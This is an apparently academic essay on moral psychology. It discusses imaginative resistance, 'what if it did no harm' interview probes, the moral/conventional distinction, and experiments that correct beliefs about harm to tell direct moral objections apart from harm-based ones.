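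In 2000, Tamar Gendler called readers' resistance to moral claims in fiction a puzzle, because authors can usually make anything true in their own stories. When an author declares that killing a baby girl was right, readers take it as the narrator's opinion and feel like replying, "That's what you think." In a 2004 example from Brian Weatherson, Jack and Jill hold up traffic by arguing in the fast lane of a highway. Craig shoots them both, traffic speeds up, and the narrator says Craig did the right thing. Weatherson distinguished readers' trouble imagining that Craig was right from their denial that he was right even within the story. He added that the sentence jars and may spoil the story.

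Philosophers disagree about whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine such things. Walton suspected that they are unable, because whether an act is right depends on ordinary facts about it, and readers can't understand how the same facts could make a murder right. Weatherson generalized this argument. If Craig did the right thing, something else in the story must make it right, but nothing in the story could. Gendler argued in 2000 that readers are unwilling, because people apply lessons from realistic fiction to their own lives and don't want to apply this one.

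Kathleen Stock doubts that there is anything special to explain. She argues that if the story added that girls in Giselda's town inevitably grow up into terrible slavery, readers could make sense of the claim that Giselda was right to kill. Her argument resembles Duncker's, since the added fact changes what the killing means to the person who does it. Weatherson replies that the original story implies there is no such fact.

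All of these stories give readers both the facts and a moral verdict to accept, whereas a stipulation probe gives them only the facts and asks for their verdict. Ben has to imagine only that Julie and Mark were not hurt, not that incest is right. Walton and Weatherson think moral claims depend on ordinary facts of this kind, so their theories give no reason to expect readers to resist this one. Nils Franzén's *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* (2021) is more encouraging for the probe. He argues that readers of fiction partly leave behind their beliefs about the world but keep their emotional attitudes. If so, Anna would set aside some of her belief in harm, while Ben would keep all of his objection.

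The puzzle still partly applies, because "nobody was harmed" isn't always a statement of fact. Someone who thinks incest degrades the people involved will count the degradation as a harm, even if those people feel happy. To this reader, the claim that the siblings were unharmed is as much a moral verdict as the claim that Craig did the right thing. A researcher can reduce the problem by stating that there was no pain, regret, illness or quarrel, instead of using the word "harm".

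People can also resist a factual claim for moral reasons. Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, give the example of being asked to imagine important cognitive differences between human races. If Gendler is right that readers worry about the lessons they take away, some may refuse to imagine harmless incest because the story looks like an argument that incest in general does no harm. Adam Green (2024) connects this refusal with moral dumbfounding. He argues that people whose moral communities consider a practice unacceptable stop treating it as open to discussion and defend the prohibition. On this view, a student who can't say why Julie and Mark were wrong may be declining to debate the question.

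### Experiments on imaginative resistance

Kim and colleagues tested whether moral and other evaluative claims are harder to imagine than factual ones. They analysed answers from 845 Americans, each of whom read one short story that ended with an odd claim. Some claims were about morality, humour or beauty, and the rest were factual. One story described a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches, then called it anything from somewhat beautiful to one of the most beautiful works ever made. Participants rated how weird the claim was, whether it was true in the story, and how difficult and how possible it was to imagine.

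The weirdness of a claim explained 27 percent of the variation in how difficult people found it to imagine, and whether the claim was evaluative or factual explained only another 2 percent. But weirdness explained 6 percent of the variation in how much people agreed that the claim was true in the story, and the type of claim explained another 13 percent. On a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), factual claims averaged 2.9 and evaluative claims 4.5.

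None of these stories involved a harmless taboo act, but the results suggest how readers might respond to one. If readers find it very strange that siblings could have sex and never suffer for it, they may find this as hard to imagine as Craig being right, but still agree that it is true in the story. The study can't establish that weirdness causes the difficulty, because the same people rated both and always rated weirdness first.

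A story's genre also affects how readily people accept its moral claims. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada published two studies in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In one, people who were less familiar with a story's genre had more difficulty imagining a morally deviant claim in it and accepting the claim as true. In the other, changing the genre changed how strongly people resisted the same claim. Readers expect realistic stories, but not Aztec or Greek myths, to follow the moral rules they live by.

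*Real Moral Options and Imaginative Resistance* proposes a related explanation, that people resist an immoral outlook more when they think people like them might actually adopt it. Haidt's story, about two modern students on vacation, is realistic and close to many readers' own lives. Readers might resist it less if a researcher set it among gods or ancient kings. But their acceptance of a marriage between sibling gods would be weak evidence of how they judge Julie and Mark.

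Bradford Skow argued in 2021 that readers resist a story's moral judgment only if they have reason to ask whether it is correct. His example is *My Side of the Mountain*, a 1959 children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old runs away to live alone in the Catskills. The boy's father finds him months later, is impressed, and goes home without him. Skow accepted this when he first read the book, though he thinks most readers would call it bad parenting if someone asked them to reflect. Researchers can't rely on participants not to reflect, because they have to ask them whether the act was wrong.

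Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes reported in 2017 that resistance also varied a good deal from person to person. According to Kim and colleagues, it was stronger among people who were more sensitive to disgust or more afraid of moral contamination. These people are probably the most likely to object to incest whether or not it does harm. If they also refuse to imagine the harmless version, researchers will learn the least about such direct objections from their answers.

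### What a credulity check can repair

A credulity check works best when people substitute their own odds for the stated facts. If the researcher asks each reader how likely it is that the siblings suffered, the researcher can correct the reader's score for any remaining belief in suffering, as the arithmetic of partial acceptance showed. A rating from 0 to 100 is better for this than a yes or no, but it needs care. In the 2020 study by Shou and colleagues, unusually many answers were exactly 50 percent, and a person may choose 50 to mean "I have no idea".

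Readers who agree that nobody suffered in the story may only be reporting what the text says. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that readers can do this while finding the claim hard to imagine, and they may then judge the act by what they think would really happen. The researcher should therefore ask what readers had in mind when they judged the act.

Excluding people who doubt the story can also bias an experiment that compares two endings. Suppose 100 readers see each ending. In each group, half have a direct objection of six points and half have none, and harm adds three points for everyone. The true averages are then three for the harmless ending and six for the harmful one. Now suppose 40 of the 50 objectors and 20 of the 50 others don't believe the harmless ending, while everyone believes the harmful one. If the researcher drops the doubters, ten objectors and 30 others remain in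 the harmless group, and their average is 1.5. Random assignment had given the two groups the same share of objectors, but the exclusions have lowered it in the harmless group. The researcher will therefore conclude that the average direct objection is 1.5 points instead of three, and that harm adds 4.5 points instead of three.

A credulity check also can't detect what readers conclude about the siblings' characters. Someone can accept that nobody suffered and still condemn the pair for being callous. To find this out, researchers need to ask placebo questions about the siblings as well as questions about harm. Two equally believable texts can also have different effects. Researchers writing for the blog Political Violence at a Glance presented the same kind of scenario either as a mock news story or as a short vignette. People found the two formats equally credible, but the short vignettes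 produced stronger effects.

The researcher also can't take every expression of disbelief at face value. When a reader says that she can't believe the siblings were unharmed, she may be reporting what she expects, or she may be refusing to grant anything in favour of an act she detests. The researcher can investigate by giving her a similar story without the taboo, in which a brother and sister start a business together and never quarrel over money. If she doubts that as well, she is probably sceptical of any story in which nothing goes wrong. If she accepts it and rejects only the story about incest, she may know of some reason why incest is more dangerous than business, or she may be reasoning as David does, and the researcher can't tell which from her rating alone.

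## Interviews and surveys that ask "what if it did no harm?"

An interviewer can ask Anna about Julie and Mark, "If nobody ever suffered in any way from what they did, would it still be wrong?" She can answer without believing that the two were unharmed. This is still a stipulation probe, but her disbelief doesn't necessarily distort her answer. The drawback is that she has to predict a judgment she has never made.

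### Taking away the rule

Developmental psychologists were already asking children "what if" questions in the 1970s, but about rules instead of harm. Elliot Turiel doubted his teacher Lawrence Kohlberg's view that children under about six call an act wrong only because they know it is likely to be punished. Turiel thought much younger children could tell a moral wrong from a breach of custom, and he needed a way to test this.

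As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test, a researcher tells a child about some familiar misbehaviour, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pajamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would be all right if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be all right at another school or in another country. Finally, the child explains why it was wrong. Researchers count the judgment as moral if the child thinks the act would still be wrong without the rule and in other places, and as conventional if the child thinks either change would make it acceptable.

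Most children say that pushing would be wrong even if the principal allowed it, usually because it hurts, but that wearing pajamas would be fine at a school that permitted it. They draw this distinction by age four, and researchers have found it in several countries and religions. Nucci and Turiel argue in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education* that children construct the distinction from their dealings with other people, which begin well before age four. Turiel doesn't think the distinction is inborn.

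So even small children can answer a hypothetical question sensibly, at least when the situation is as easy to imagine as a school without a dress rule. But the question about rules can't distinguish Anna from Ben. Anna would still condemn sex between siblings if it were legal, because legalizing it would make it no safer, and Ben would still condemn it too. Another reader, Emma, objects to incest only because it is against the law.

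| Reader | Objects to | Still wrong if no rule forbade it? | Still wrong if it did no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | the harm | yes | no |
| Ben | the act itself | yes | yes |
| Emma | breaking the law | no | yes |

Emma will call even harmless incest wrong as long as the law forbids it, so she has a direct objection, as Ben does. An interviewer has to ask about the rule to learn that she would not object to the siblings' incest in a country that allowed it.

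People's answers don't always fit the table. In 1993 Nucci and Turiel found that orthodox Jewish children thought it wrong to break various religious rules even if an authority permitted it, but didn't think the same acts were wrong for everyone. Daniel Kelly and colleagues in 2007, and Daniel Fessler and colleagues in 2015, asked about acts such as whipping and wife beating instead of playground misbehaviour. Many answers departed from Turiel's pattern, though other researchers have disputed the studies' methods and analyses. People's judgment of an act may depend on the rules even when the act does grave harm.

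In 2002, Shaun Nichols asked people the question about rules using the case of a man at a dinner party who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts had said guests could spit in their food or drink, and they explained that it was disgusting. Nichols concluded that strong feelings such as disgust can have the same effect on judgment as harm, making people treat a rule as more than a convention even when breaking it harms nobody.

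Nichols hadn't asked participants whether Bill's spitting harmed anybody. When Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and did ask, 71 percent of participants thought that Bill had negatively affected the other guests. These people were also more likely to say that he shouldn't spit even with the hosts' permission. Nichols had removed the rule against spitting but not the belief that it did harm.

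The hosts' permission could also reduce the harm, since guests who are used to spitting may not be upset by it. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pointed out in 2014 that some harms depend on customs that people could agree to change. Someone answering a question about Bill needs to think a little to notice this. In their American sample, people who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more selective about which acts they said would be wrong whatever the custom. So two people with the same values may answer a "what if" question differently because one thinks it through further.

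### Changing the assumed facts

Turiel's group came to think that many moral disagreements reflect different "informational assumptions", their term for beliefs about how the world works. To test this, an interviewer has to change the assumed fact but keep the rule the same, as Cecilia Wainryb did in a 1991 study. One of her topics was the physical punishment of children, which people may accept because they think it teaches children to behave. When participants assumed different facts, they often judged such acts differently.

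This finding is now part of the standard account of moral development. Rottman and Young cite it in *Mechanisms of Moral Development* (2014) when they describe how children use factual beliefs to interpret what they see. In *Moral Development in Culture* (2005), Wainryb reviews later studies in which people's judgments also varied with what they believed the participants in an event were thinking, and with how those participants responded.

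But people can change their verdict because of an assumed fact unrelated to the amount of harm. Nucci and Turiel interviewed children and adolescents aged seven to seventeen about hitting someone who has hit you first. At every age, at least half said that a child would have a right to hit back. When the interviewers described the attacker as a child who couldn't control his emotions, at least 90 percent said that hitting back would be wrong. The blow would presumably hurt an ordinary attacker just as much, but this attacker was less to blame. A changed verdict therefore doesn't by itself show that the person was responding to harm.

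In a 1991 study, Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American high school and college students about killing and rape, which they expected everyone to condemn as harmful, and about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, which they expected to divide people. They asked whether each act was all right, whether it would be all right if the law or common practice were different, and why. They inferred whether students thought anyone was harmed from the reasons they gave, rather than asking directly. Many of the students who thought abortion was wrong said it harmed the unborn child, and many students condemned pornography because they believed it did harm.

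Students' beliefs about harm matched their verdicts, as Turiel's theory predicts. They would also match if some students, like David, believed pornography was harmful because they already objected to it. An interviewer could investigate this by asking students what they would think if pornography had no effect on how people treated each other. Someone who condemns it only for its effects should then withdraw the objection.

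Such a question is harder to write about abortion. "Suppose that the fetus feels nothing" states a possible fact, but "Suppose that the fetus is not a child" is at least partly a moral claim, because calling it a child already implies that it deserves protection. A student who accepted the second supposition would give up part of a moral view as well as a belief about harm, so a change of verdict wouldn't show that the original objection was factual.

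The students who condemned incest by appeal to normality, religion or custom are more likely to resemble Ben. Many of them made judgments that met Turiel's own test for a moral judgment, but he and his coauthors chose to keep the word "moral" for judgments about harm, fairness and rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a choice of terminology. It doesn't make the students' objection depend on harm. However, someone who appeals to the "biological order" may be thinking of sick children, and nobody asked these students to suppose that no sick children would be born.

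More recently, Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions*, tried to vary people's assumptions by changing the country they considered. The first study asked American liberals and conservatives how relevant various considerations were to right and wrong while they imagined being in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the second, participants read about the government of the United States, Iran or an invented country called Kasbara violating the rights of a minority. Liberals' and conservatives' judgments did not differ significantly across the versions in either study. Rampy infers that people judge by intuition and add factual assumptions afterwards.

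This is weak evidence against Turiel's side. Naming a country doesn't tell participants what would happen there, so they could have kept the same beliefs about the consequences in every version. Someone who thinks that persecution causes misery will presumably think so about both Iran and Kasbara. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* that liberals and conservatives both judge by harm but disagree about who or what is vulnerable to it. To test this with a "what if" question, a researcher would have to change the assumed vulnerability, for example by asking a conservative to suppose that an insult can't hurt God.

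### The son who ate chicken

The most important dispute over assumed facts is between Richard Shweder and Turiel, who interpreted the views of people in Bhubaneswar on a widow's diet very differently. Shweder (2012) describes in *Culture and moral development* how his team interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen from Brahman and "Untouchable" communities. They asked about matters including forms of address, sleeping arrangements, begging and wife beating. Indians and Americans agreed that it is wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. But the Indians considered it a serious moral offence for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

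In their 1987 study, Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller treated the son's meal as harmless, like the widow's. Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied the same year that the informants believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation, a belief Shweder and Miller had themselves reported in 1985. If Americans believed that eating chicken would do this, they might well condemn the son too.

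As with the widow, holding the belief doesn't show whether the condemnation depended on it, and the interviews couldn't settle this because the questions were about rules and customs. An interviewer would have to ask, "Suppose that what the son eats makes no difference to his father's soul. Is it still wrong for him to eat chicken?" An informant who says no is like Anna, and one who says yes has a direct objection, perhaps to the disrespect.

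The informant may well find the question absurd, as Brandt expected his Hopi informants would. For someone who believes that a father's soul depends on his son's conduct, supposing that the conduct does no harm changes the purpose of mourning. Cases from everyday life are unlikely to help. If the danger to the soul passes when the period of mourning ends, the rule against eating chicken probably ends then too, so an informant who approves of a later meal could be responding to the absence of either the danger or the rule.

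A researcher could instead ask the Americans to suppose that the meal really would deprive the father of salvation. If the Indians rate the son's act eight out of ten for wrongness, and the Americans, who otherwise have no objection, also rate it eight under this supposition, the harm alone would be enough to explain the Indians' verdict, provided that both groups give it the same weight. If the Americans rate it only five, the three-point gap could reflect a direct objection among the Indians, or it could mean that Americans give less weight to the fate of a soul. This is another identifiability tie, and only the Indians' own answers could show which explanation is right.

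Two studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, published in 2016 and 2020, give Shweder some support. The researchers used stories like Haidt's, including one about a person who defecates in a Buddhist temple, and asked whether anyone was harmed. They also asked Turiel's questions, including the one about authority, which Haidt had left out. For many of the acts they called harmless, participants still gave the answers that Turiel's school counts as moral. This is better evidence than Shweder had in 1987, though the question about harm, like Haidt's about the flag, concerned only a single act.

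Wainryb objects to treating the people of a town as though they shared one outlook. In her work with Turiel among the Druze of northern Israel, a strongly patriarchal community, both women and men judged that a wife or daughter should give way when her husband or father objected to what she was doing. But the women and girls also said that a wife who refused might be divorced, thrown out or beaten, and most of them thought the man's demands were unfair. A Druze woman may say that a wife shouldn't disobey because she respects the hierarchy or because of what she believes the husband will do.

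This is a belief about harm, but the harm comes from the people who enforce the rule. To find out how much the woman's verdict depends on this belief, an interviewer would have to ask, "What if her husband would do nothing to her?" Similarly, a neighbour may condemn the widow in Bhubaneswar for eating fish because the spirit of her dead husband would suffer, or because of how her living relatives would treat her. An interviewer would need a different question to test each belief.

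### People who say nothing would change their minds

Survey researchers have put such hypotheticals to much larger groups, usually about public policies. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross (1983) questioned 500 residents of northern California. Of these, 59 percent favoured the death penalty, 31 percent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Ellsworth and Ross asked people on both sides what they would think if their beliefs about whether executions deter murder turned out to be wrong. Respondents generally said their position would stay the same.

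People also tended to endorse every reason they were offered that favoured their own side. Ellsworth and Ross suggested that the attitude came first, as an emotional expression of the kind of person someone thinks they are, and that people added the reasons afterwards. The answers fit this explanation well, but they would also fit people who really do have several reasons, only one of which is deterrence.

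Suppose a man's support for the death penalty is nine out of ten. Four points come from his belief that murderers deserve to die, three from his belief in deterrence, and two from the thought that a dead murderer can't kill again. If he learned that executions deter nobody, his support would fall to six. He would still truthfully say he was in favour, although more than half of his original support rested on beliefs about consequences. Ellsworth and Ross's question removes deterrence but leaves his belief that executions prevent murderers from killing again.

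Opponents, by contrast, have to suppose that executions do deter murder. This adds a benefit to the act they condemn but doesn't remove its harm, because the prisoner still dies. An opponent who remains opposed may therefore object to killing as such, or may care a great deal about the harm to the person executed, including the chance that he is innocent. Only a question that removes the harm can isolate a direct objection, and researchers can't ask respondents to imagine a harmless execution.

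Surveys about genetically modified food have the same difficulty in a milder form. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans representative of the population in age, gender and income. Sixty-four percent opposed genetic modification, and 71 percent of these opponents (45 percent of everyone surveyed) agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. Scott and colleagues called this group absolutists and concluded that evidence about risks and benefits would not change their minds.

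They also found that absolutists were more easily disgusted in general than other people, and more disgusted by the thought of eating modified food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for how people rated the risks and benefits. If disgust causes the opposition, many absolutists probably resemble Ben.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) disputed this in *What Lies Beneath?* They argued that Scott and colleagues had used a poor measure of disgust, because people can score highly on it without being especially prone to disgust in the strict sense, a reluctance to have something in one's mouth. When Royzman's team measured that reluctance, it didn't predict opposition to modified food. Inbar and Scott replied in 2018, challenging the new measure and presenting further data. Royzman's team answered that people mostly feel worry and suspicion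 when they think about modified food.

The argument over how to measure disgust matters here because people worry about things they think might hurt them. If absolutists are mainly worried, many of them may hold a belief about harm that they can't set aside, even when the question describes the risks as minor. Minor risks are also still risks, so an opponent who thinks that even small risks to the whole food supply are unacceptable could sincerely agree with the statement and have no objection to a food that carried no risk.

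Scott and colleagues took their statement from research on protected values, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's term for values that people say nobody should trade for anything else. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested whether people mean this. Someone who says that nobody should ever destroy a natural forest, for instance, may not have considered a case in which clearing an acre would stop an epidemic. When participants thought about counterexamples to their own statements, many became less willing to call the value absolute. People who held protected values would also accept trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely enough.

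Baron and Leshner concluded that these statements are often strong opinions that people haven't thought through. Their results cast doubt on whether the objections in the survey on modified food were absolute, but less on whether they were direct, since a direct objection can still allow exceptions. Ben might agree that a brother and sister should have sex if a kidnapper would otherwise kill their parents. He would then have given up the claim that incest is wrong no matter what, but he would still think it was wrong of Julie and Mark, who had no such excuse.

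Participants who backed down may also have felt cornered, as the students in Royzman's study did when an interviewer argued with them about Julie and Mark. A person who can't answer a counterexample may concede the point without changing how they feel about the act.

### Predicting one's own judgment

People who say "no matter what" may be describing how strongly they feel. A parent who tells a child, "I wouldn't let you go to that party for a million dollars," hasn't considered whether the money would change the decision. Someone who thinks modified food is very dangerous will have strong feelings about it, and a survey that lets people agree or disagree with an absolute statement gives them an obvious way to express such feelings.

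People who choose the absolute statement only for emphasis could change the result a good deal. Suppose that 42 of every 100 opponents of modified food would want it banned even if it were safe, and that the other 58 object only because they think it is dangerous. If half of these 58 choose the absolute statement for emphasis, the survey will show 71 absolutists, the same share that Scott and colleagues found. Nobody knows how many people answer this way, but Baron and Leshner's results suggest that the number isn't small.

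Emphasis makes direct objections look more common than they are. People can also mispredict their own reactions in a way that makes direct objections look less common. David thinks he condemns incest because it leads to suffering, although his objection is actually what makes him believe in the suffering. If asked what he would think if nobody suffered, he may sincerely answer that he would have no problem with it. But if he became convinced that nobody suffered, he might find that he objected as much as ever. An interviewer who took his word would class him with Anna.

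People are probably better at some of these predictions than at others. A four-year-old who says that pajamas would be fine at another school knows what it is like to do things differently in different places. An adult who has believed for forty years that executions prevent murders has no experience of judging them without that belief. The man whose support rests on three reasons would have to estimate how much each contributes, and he may never have thought about one without the others.

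Researchers can learn more by asking for a score than for a yes or no, because a respondent could then report that his support would fall from, say, nine to six. They can also ask him to suppose that none of the consequences he mentioned would occur, and check whether any others come to mind, before asking for a new verdict.

Even with either change, a researcher who wants to test the prediction still has to record what people say they would think, give them evidence that actually changes their belief, and compare their new verdict with the one they predicted.

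## Experiments that correct beliefs about harm, and the problem of demand effects

In a belief-correction probe, people rate an act's harm and wrongness before and after they read real evidence about its consequences. A randomly chosen comparison group answers the same questions at the same times but reads about something else.

The researcher needs the comparison group because answers can change without any evidence. Suppose both groups begin with an average condemnation of 7 and put the chance of harm at 70 percent. After seeing the evidence, the informed group lowers its condemnation to 4.9 and its estimate of harm to 40 percent. The uninformed group still says 70 percent, but its condemnation falls to 6.4, perhaps because people answer more mildly when they hear a shocking question for the second time. With only the informed group, the researcher would divide the fall of 2.1 points by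 0.3 and get a weight on harm (k) of 7, which leaves a direct objection (d) of 7 − 7 × 0.7 = 2.1. Subtracting the 0.6 points that condemnation fell without evidence leaves 1.5 points, which gives k = 5 and d = 3.5.

The meaning of a change in condemnation, or of no change, depends on what happened to the belief.

| Belief in harm | Condemnation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | People condemned the act partly for its harm, unless the evidence changed their values or they wanted to please the researcher |
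| Falls | Stays | People object directly, unless they have thought of another harm |
| Stays | Stays | The evidence failed to persuade, so their reasons remain unknown |
| Stays | Falls | The evidence changed people's values, or they were being polite |

Averages can mislead even a researcher who measures both belief and condemnation. Suppose half of the participants are like Anna, who has no direct objection, and half are like David, who believes in the harm because he objects to the act. At first, everyone scores the act at 7 and puts the chance of harm at 70 percent. The Annas accept the evidence and lower their answers to 1 and 10 percent, while the Davids dismiss it and keep both answers. Average condemnation falls from 7 to 4 and average belief from 0.7 to 0.4, so the formulas give k = 10 and d = 0. The researcher concludes that nobody objects directly, although half of the participants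 do. Looking at each person's answers would avoid this error but would not show why the Davids condemn the act.

### Evidence that spanking does harm

The best-known experiments of this kind tell people that something many of them accept is harmful. In *Research findings can change attitudes about corporal punishment* (Holden, Brown and colleagues, 2014), 118 adults without children read very brief summaries of research linking corporal punishment to problems in children, and their attitudes to it became less favourable. Having to process the summaries actively made no real difference, although the researchers had expected it to produce a bigger change.

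Both of these groups had read the research, so neither could show how attitudes would have changed without it. A second study, with 520 parents, included a group that received no new information. The informed parents became less favourable to spanking, while the uninformed parents did not change. Holden and colleagues report a small to medium effect size of 0.40 for attitudes in both studies. Parents who hadn't already known about the research changed more than those who had, as we would expect if the information caused the change. However, parents who already knew about it may also have approved of spanking less to begin with, which would have left less room for change.

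UPI (2014) reported that 47 percent of parents approved less of spanking after reading the summaries, but close to half of parents' scores would fall anyway if their answers simply varied a little from one questionnaire to the next. The lack of change in the uninformed group is much better evidence that the summaries worked.

A fall in approval doesn't show how much the parents' belief in harm changed, or whether that belief caused the fall. Questionnaires about spanking can also include statements about whether it works, so some of the apparent change in attitude may just be the change in belief. Because the summaries added a harm, the experiment can show how much harm matters to parents, but not whether they would object to spanking if it were harmless.

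A 2005 experiment measured both belief and judgment. Education majors answered questions before and after they read about how well corporal punishment works and what side effects it has. Those who changed their minds about using it as parents had also learned more about its ineffectiveness. Students who had thought of it as bad-tasting medicine, unpleasant but necessary, were the most likely to go from defending it to opposing it. Someone who thinks this way has no reason to approve of spanking once they stop believing that it works. But the study compared students who changed their minds with students who didn't, rather than randomly assigned groups, so some may have turned against spanking for another reason and then paid more attention to the evidence against it.

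The same information can affect some people and not others. *Effects of Religiosity and Informational Interventions on Spanking Support* (Fowler, Stevenson and Becker, 2018) found that a summary of the dangers of spanking reduced support for it only among parents who habitually spanked. The other parents may have already believed in the dangers.

*Spanking Among Conservative Christians* (2026) surveyed websites and found eight that recommended spanking for misbehaviour, all belonging to Christian organisations. A parent who thinks that God requires spanking might accept that it harms children in some ways and still feel bound to do it. *Changing Attitudes About Spanking Among Conservative Christians* therefore combined research evidence with alternative interpretations of the Bible, and attitudes changed. This may be a good way to reduce spanking, but it can't show whether the attitudes rested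 on beliefs about harm or on values, because it challenges two possible reasons for spanking at once.

### Teaching students about animal suffering

Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, followed students through an introductory psychology course at the University of Toronto. The professor often discussed animal welfare and the abilities of animals that people eat, and halfway through the course the students had to write an opinion piece on whether humans should eat meat. At the start, middle and end of the course, students received questionnaires about how far they saw eating meat as a moral issue, how much suffering they thought it caused, and how they felt about it, and 611 students answered at least one.

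The researchers sorted 135 students who had answered all three questionnaires by how their answers changed. Of these, 48 came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, 40 had seen it that way from the start, and 47 hardly changed. The study had no comparison group taking a course that left animals out, and sorting people this way will turn up some whose answers rose even if the teaching did nothing. Only 265 students completed the last questionnaire, compared with 558 at the start, and those who cared about animals may have been more willing to continue.

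The answers about suffering are the most relevant to harm beliefs, but they predicted moralization less strongly than the emotions did. When a student's belief that eating meat causes suffering rose by one point on a five-point scale, their moralization score rose by 0.13. A one-point rise in guilt, disgust and similar emotions went with a rise of 0.33. These emotions also predicted how students would see the issue at the next questionnaire, about five weeks later, but the belief about suffering did not significantly predict this. When the researchers considered all the predictors together, only the emotions and "moral piggybacking" (connecting an issue with moral principles one already holds) still predicted moralization.

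Many students probably knew before the course that animals suffer for meat but had given it little thought. The professor may have persuaded them to care more about a harm they already believed in. In the arithmetic of condemnation, p would then stay the same while k rose, and a researcher who assumed that only beliefs had changed would misread the result. However, the questionnaire had one question about suffering and six about the emotions. One question is a less reliable measure than six, and this alone would make belief look less important than it was.

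Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge that some students may just have said what they thought the professor wanted to hear. They ran two more studies with their own course, which consisted of about a month of videos designed to make people see eating meat as a moral issue. Emotions and piggybacking again seemed to be the main routes to moralization. But upsetting videos do much more than correct a factual belief, so they are even less suitable for finding out what someone valued beforehand.

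### When the belief changes but the attitude doesn't

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and people with larger estimates usually have less favourable views of immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments, run over 11 years, that tested whether correcting the estimates would improve those views. In some versions, the researchers asked people how many of every 100 US residents were born abroad, then mentioned a news story giving the Census Bureau's figure, about 12. They hoped this would make people feel less as if someone was correcting them.

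According to the team's summary, reprinted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), estimates of the immigrant population fell by 6 points among people who saw the right figure and by 11 among those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected.

Correct information changed people's attitudes toward immigration little, and not always in the same direction. Hopkins and colleagues asked people whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer). In 2006, people who guessed and were then corrected averaged 3.74, while those who only guessed averaged 3.51, so the correction seemed to make them less welcoming. In 2008, the difference was in the opposite direction, with an average of 3.53 for those who saw the right figure and 3.83 for those who guessed. Two experiments in 2010 showed no significant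 effect when combined. People who had overestimated the most were no more likely than others to become more welcoming.

The results suggest that hostility to immigration doesn't depend much on the number of immigrants, but they leave open whether opponents object to immigration directly or because they believe it is harmful. Most people who worry about the number presumably do so because they think immigrants will take jobs or change the American way of life, and the experiments didn't consistently change these beliefs either. Other researchers gave Americans five statistics at once, about immigrants' characteristics as well as their number, and this did improve attitudes to legal immigrants.

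*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, by Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), comes closer to testing a harm belief. They told Americans how much Mexican immigrants really use welfare. Attitudes again changed little, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that people revised their idea of what was acceptable so that they could keep their attitude.

Suppose a man thinks that 40 percent of some group receive welfare and says that 20 percent would be fine. After learning that the true figure is 20 percent, he says that anything above 10 percent is too much. He may have objected to the group all along and only used welfare to justify his objection, or reading about welfare may have made him care about it more. Rovelo and colleagues favour an explanation like the first. Researchers could detect this kind of revision more easily by asking people what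 level they would accept both before and after telling them the real one.

Fact-checks of politicians can have a similar result. In 2020, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood published two experiments on claims that Donald Trump had made about crime and jobs during the 2016 campaign. Reading a fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, even if they supported Trump, but didn't lower their opinion of him. His supporters may still have cared about crime and honesty, but preferred him for other reasons even after learning that he was wrong about one statistic. Someone's opinion of a candidate depends on far more than any single fact, so it is a poor substitute for their judgment of a particular act.

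### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Correcting a belief can fail even when people accept that they had no good evidence for it. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross showed this in 1980 by giving students case histories of firefighters. Some read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. The researchers then revealed that they had made the cases up. Students still tended to believe whichever theory their cases had supported. This seems to be partly because they had thought of explanations for it. A student who has worked out that a bold firefighter will act quickly in an emergency can still find this plausible after learning that the case was invented.

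These students had held their theories for less than an hour, whereas Anna may have believed for years that incest ruins families and can probably think of several ways it might. If a researcher shows her that a famous case was fabricated, she may agree and still expect harm. As long as the researcher asks about her belief again, he will see that it hasn't changed and won't draw a false conclusion, but the experiment won't reveal much about her. A better correction would address her explanations one by one, and a long conversation with a person or an AI system may do this better than a page of text.

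Beliefs that come from the moral judgment itself, as David's does, are harder to deal with. The main evidence that people like him exist comes from three studies Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published in 2013. The more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. This was true both in invented dilemmas and for real issues such as capital punishment.

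Those correlations could also have arisen because people condemned whatever they thought was harmful. In their third study, Liu and Ditto therefore had people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was either right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about the consequences of capital punishment, but they changed people's beliefs about its good and bad effects as well as their moral views.

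This is strong evidence that a moral view can produce a factual belief, though it doesn't show that such beliefs always arise this way. Readers of an essay against executions may also have remembered factual arguments, such as the risk of killing an innocent person. Some may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to agree with the essay.

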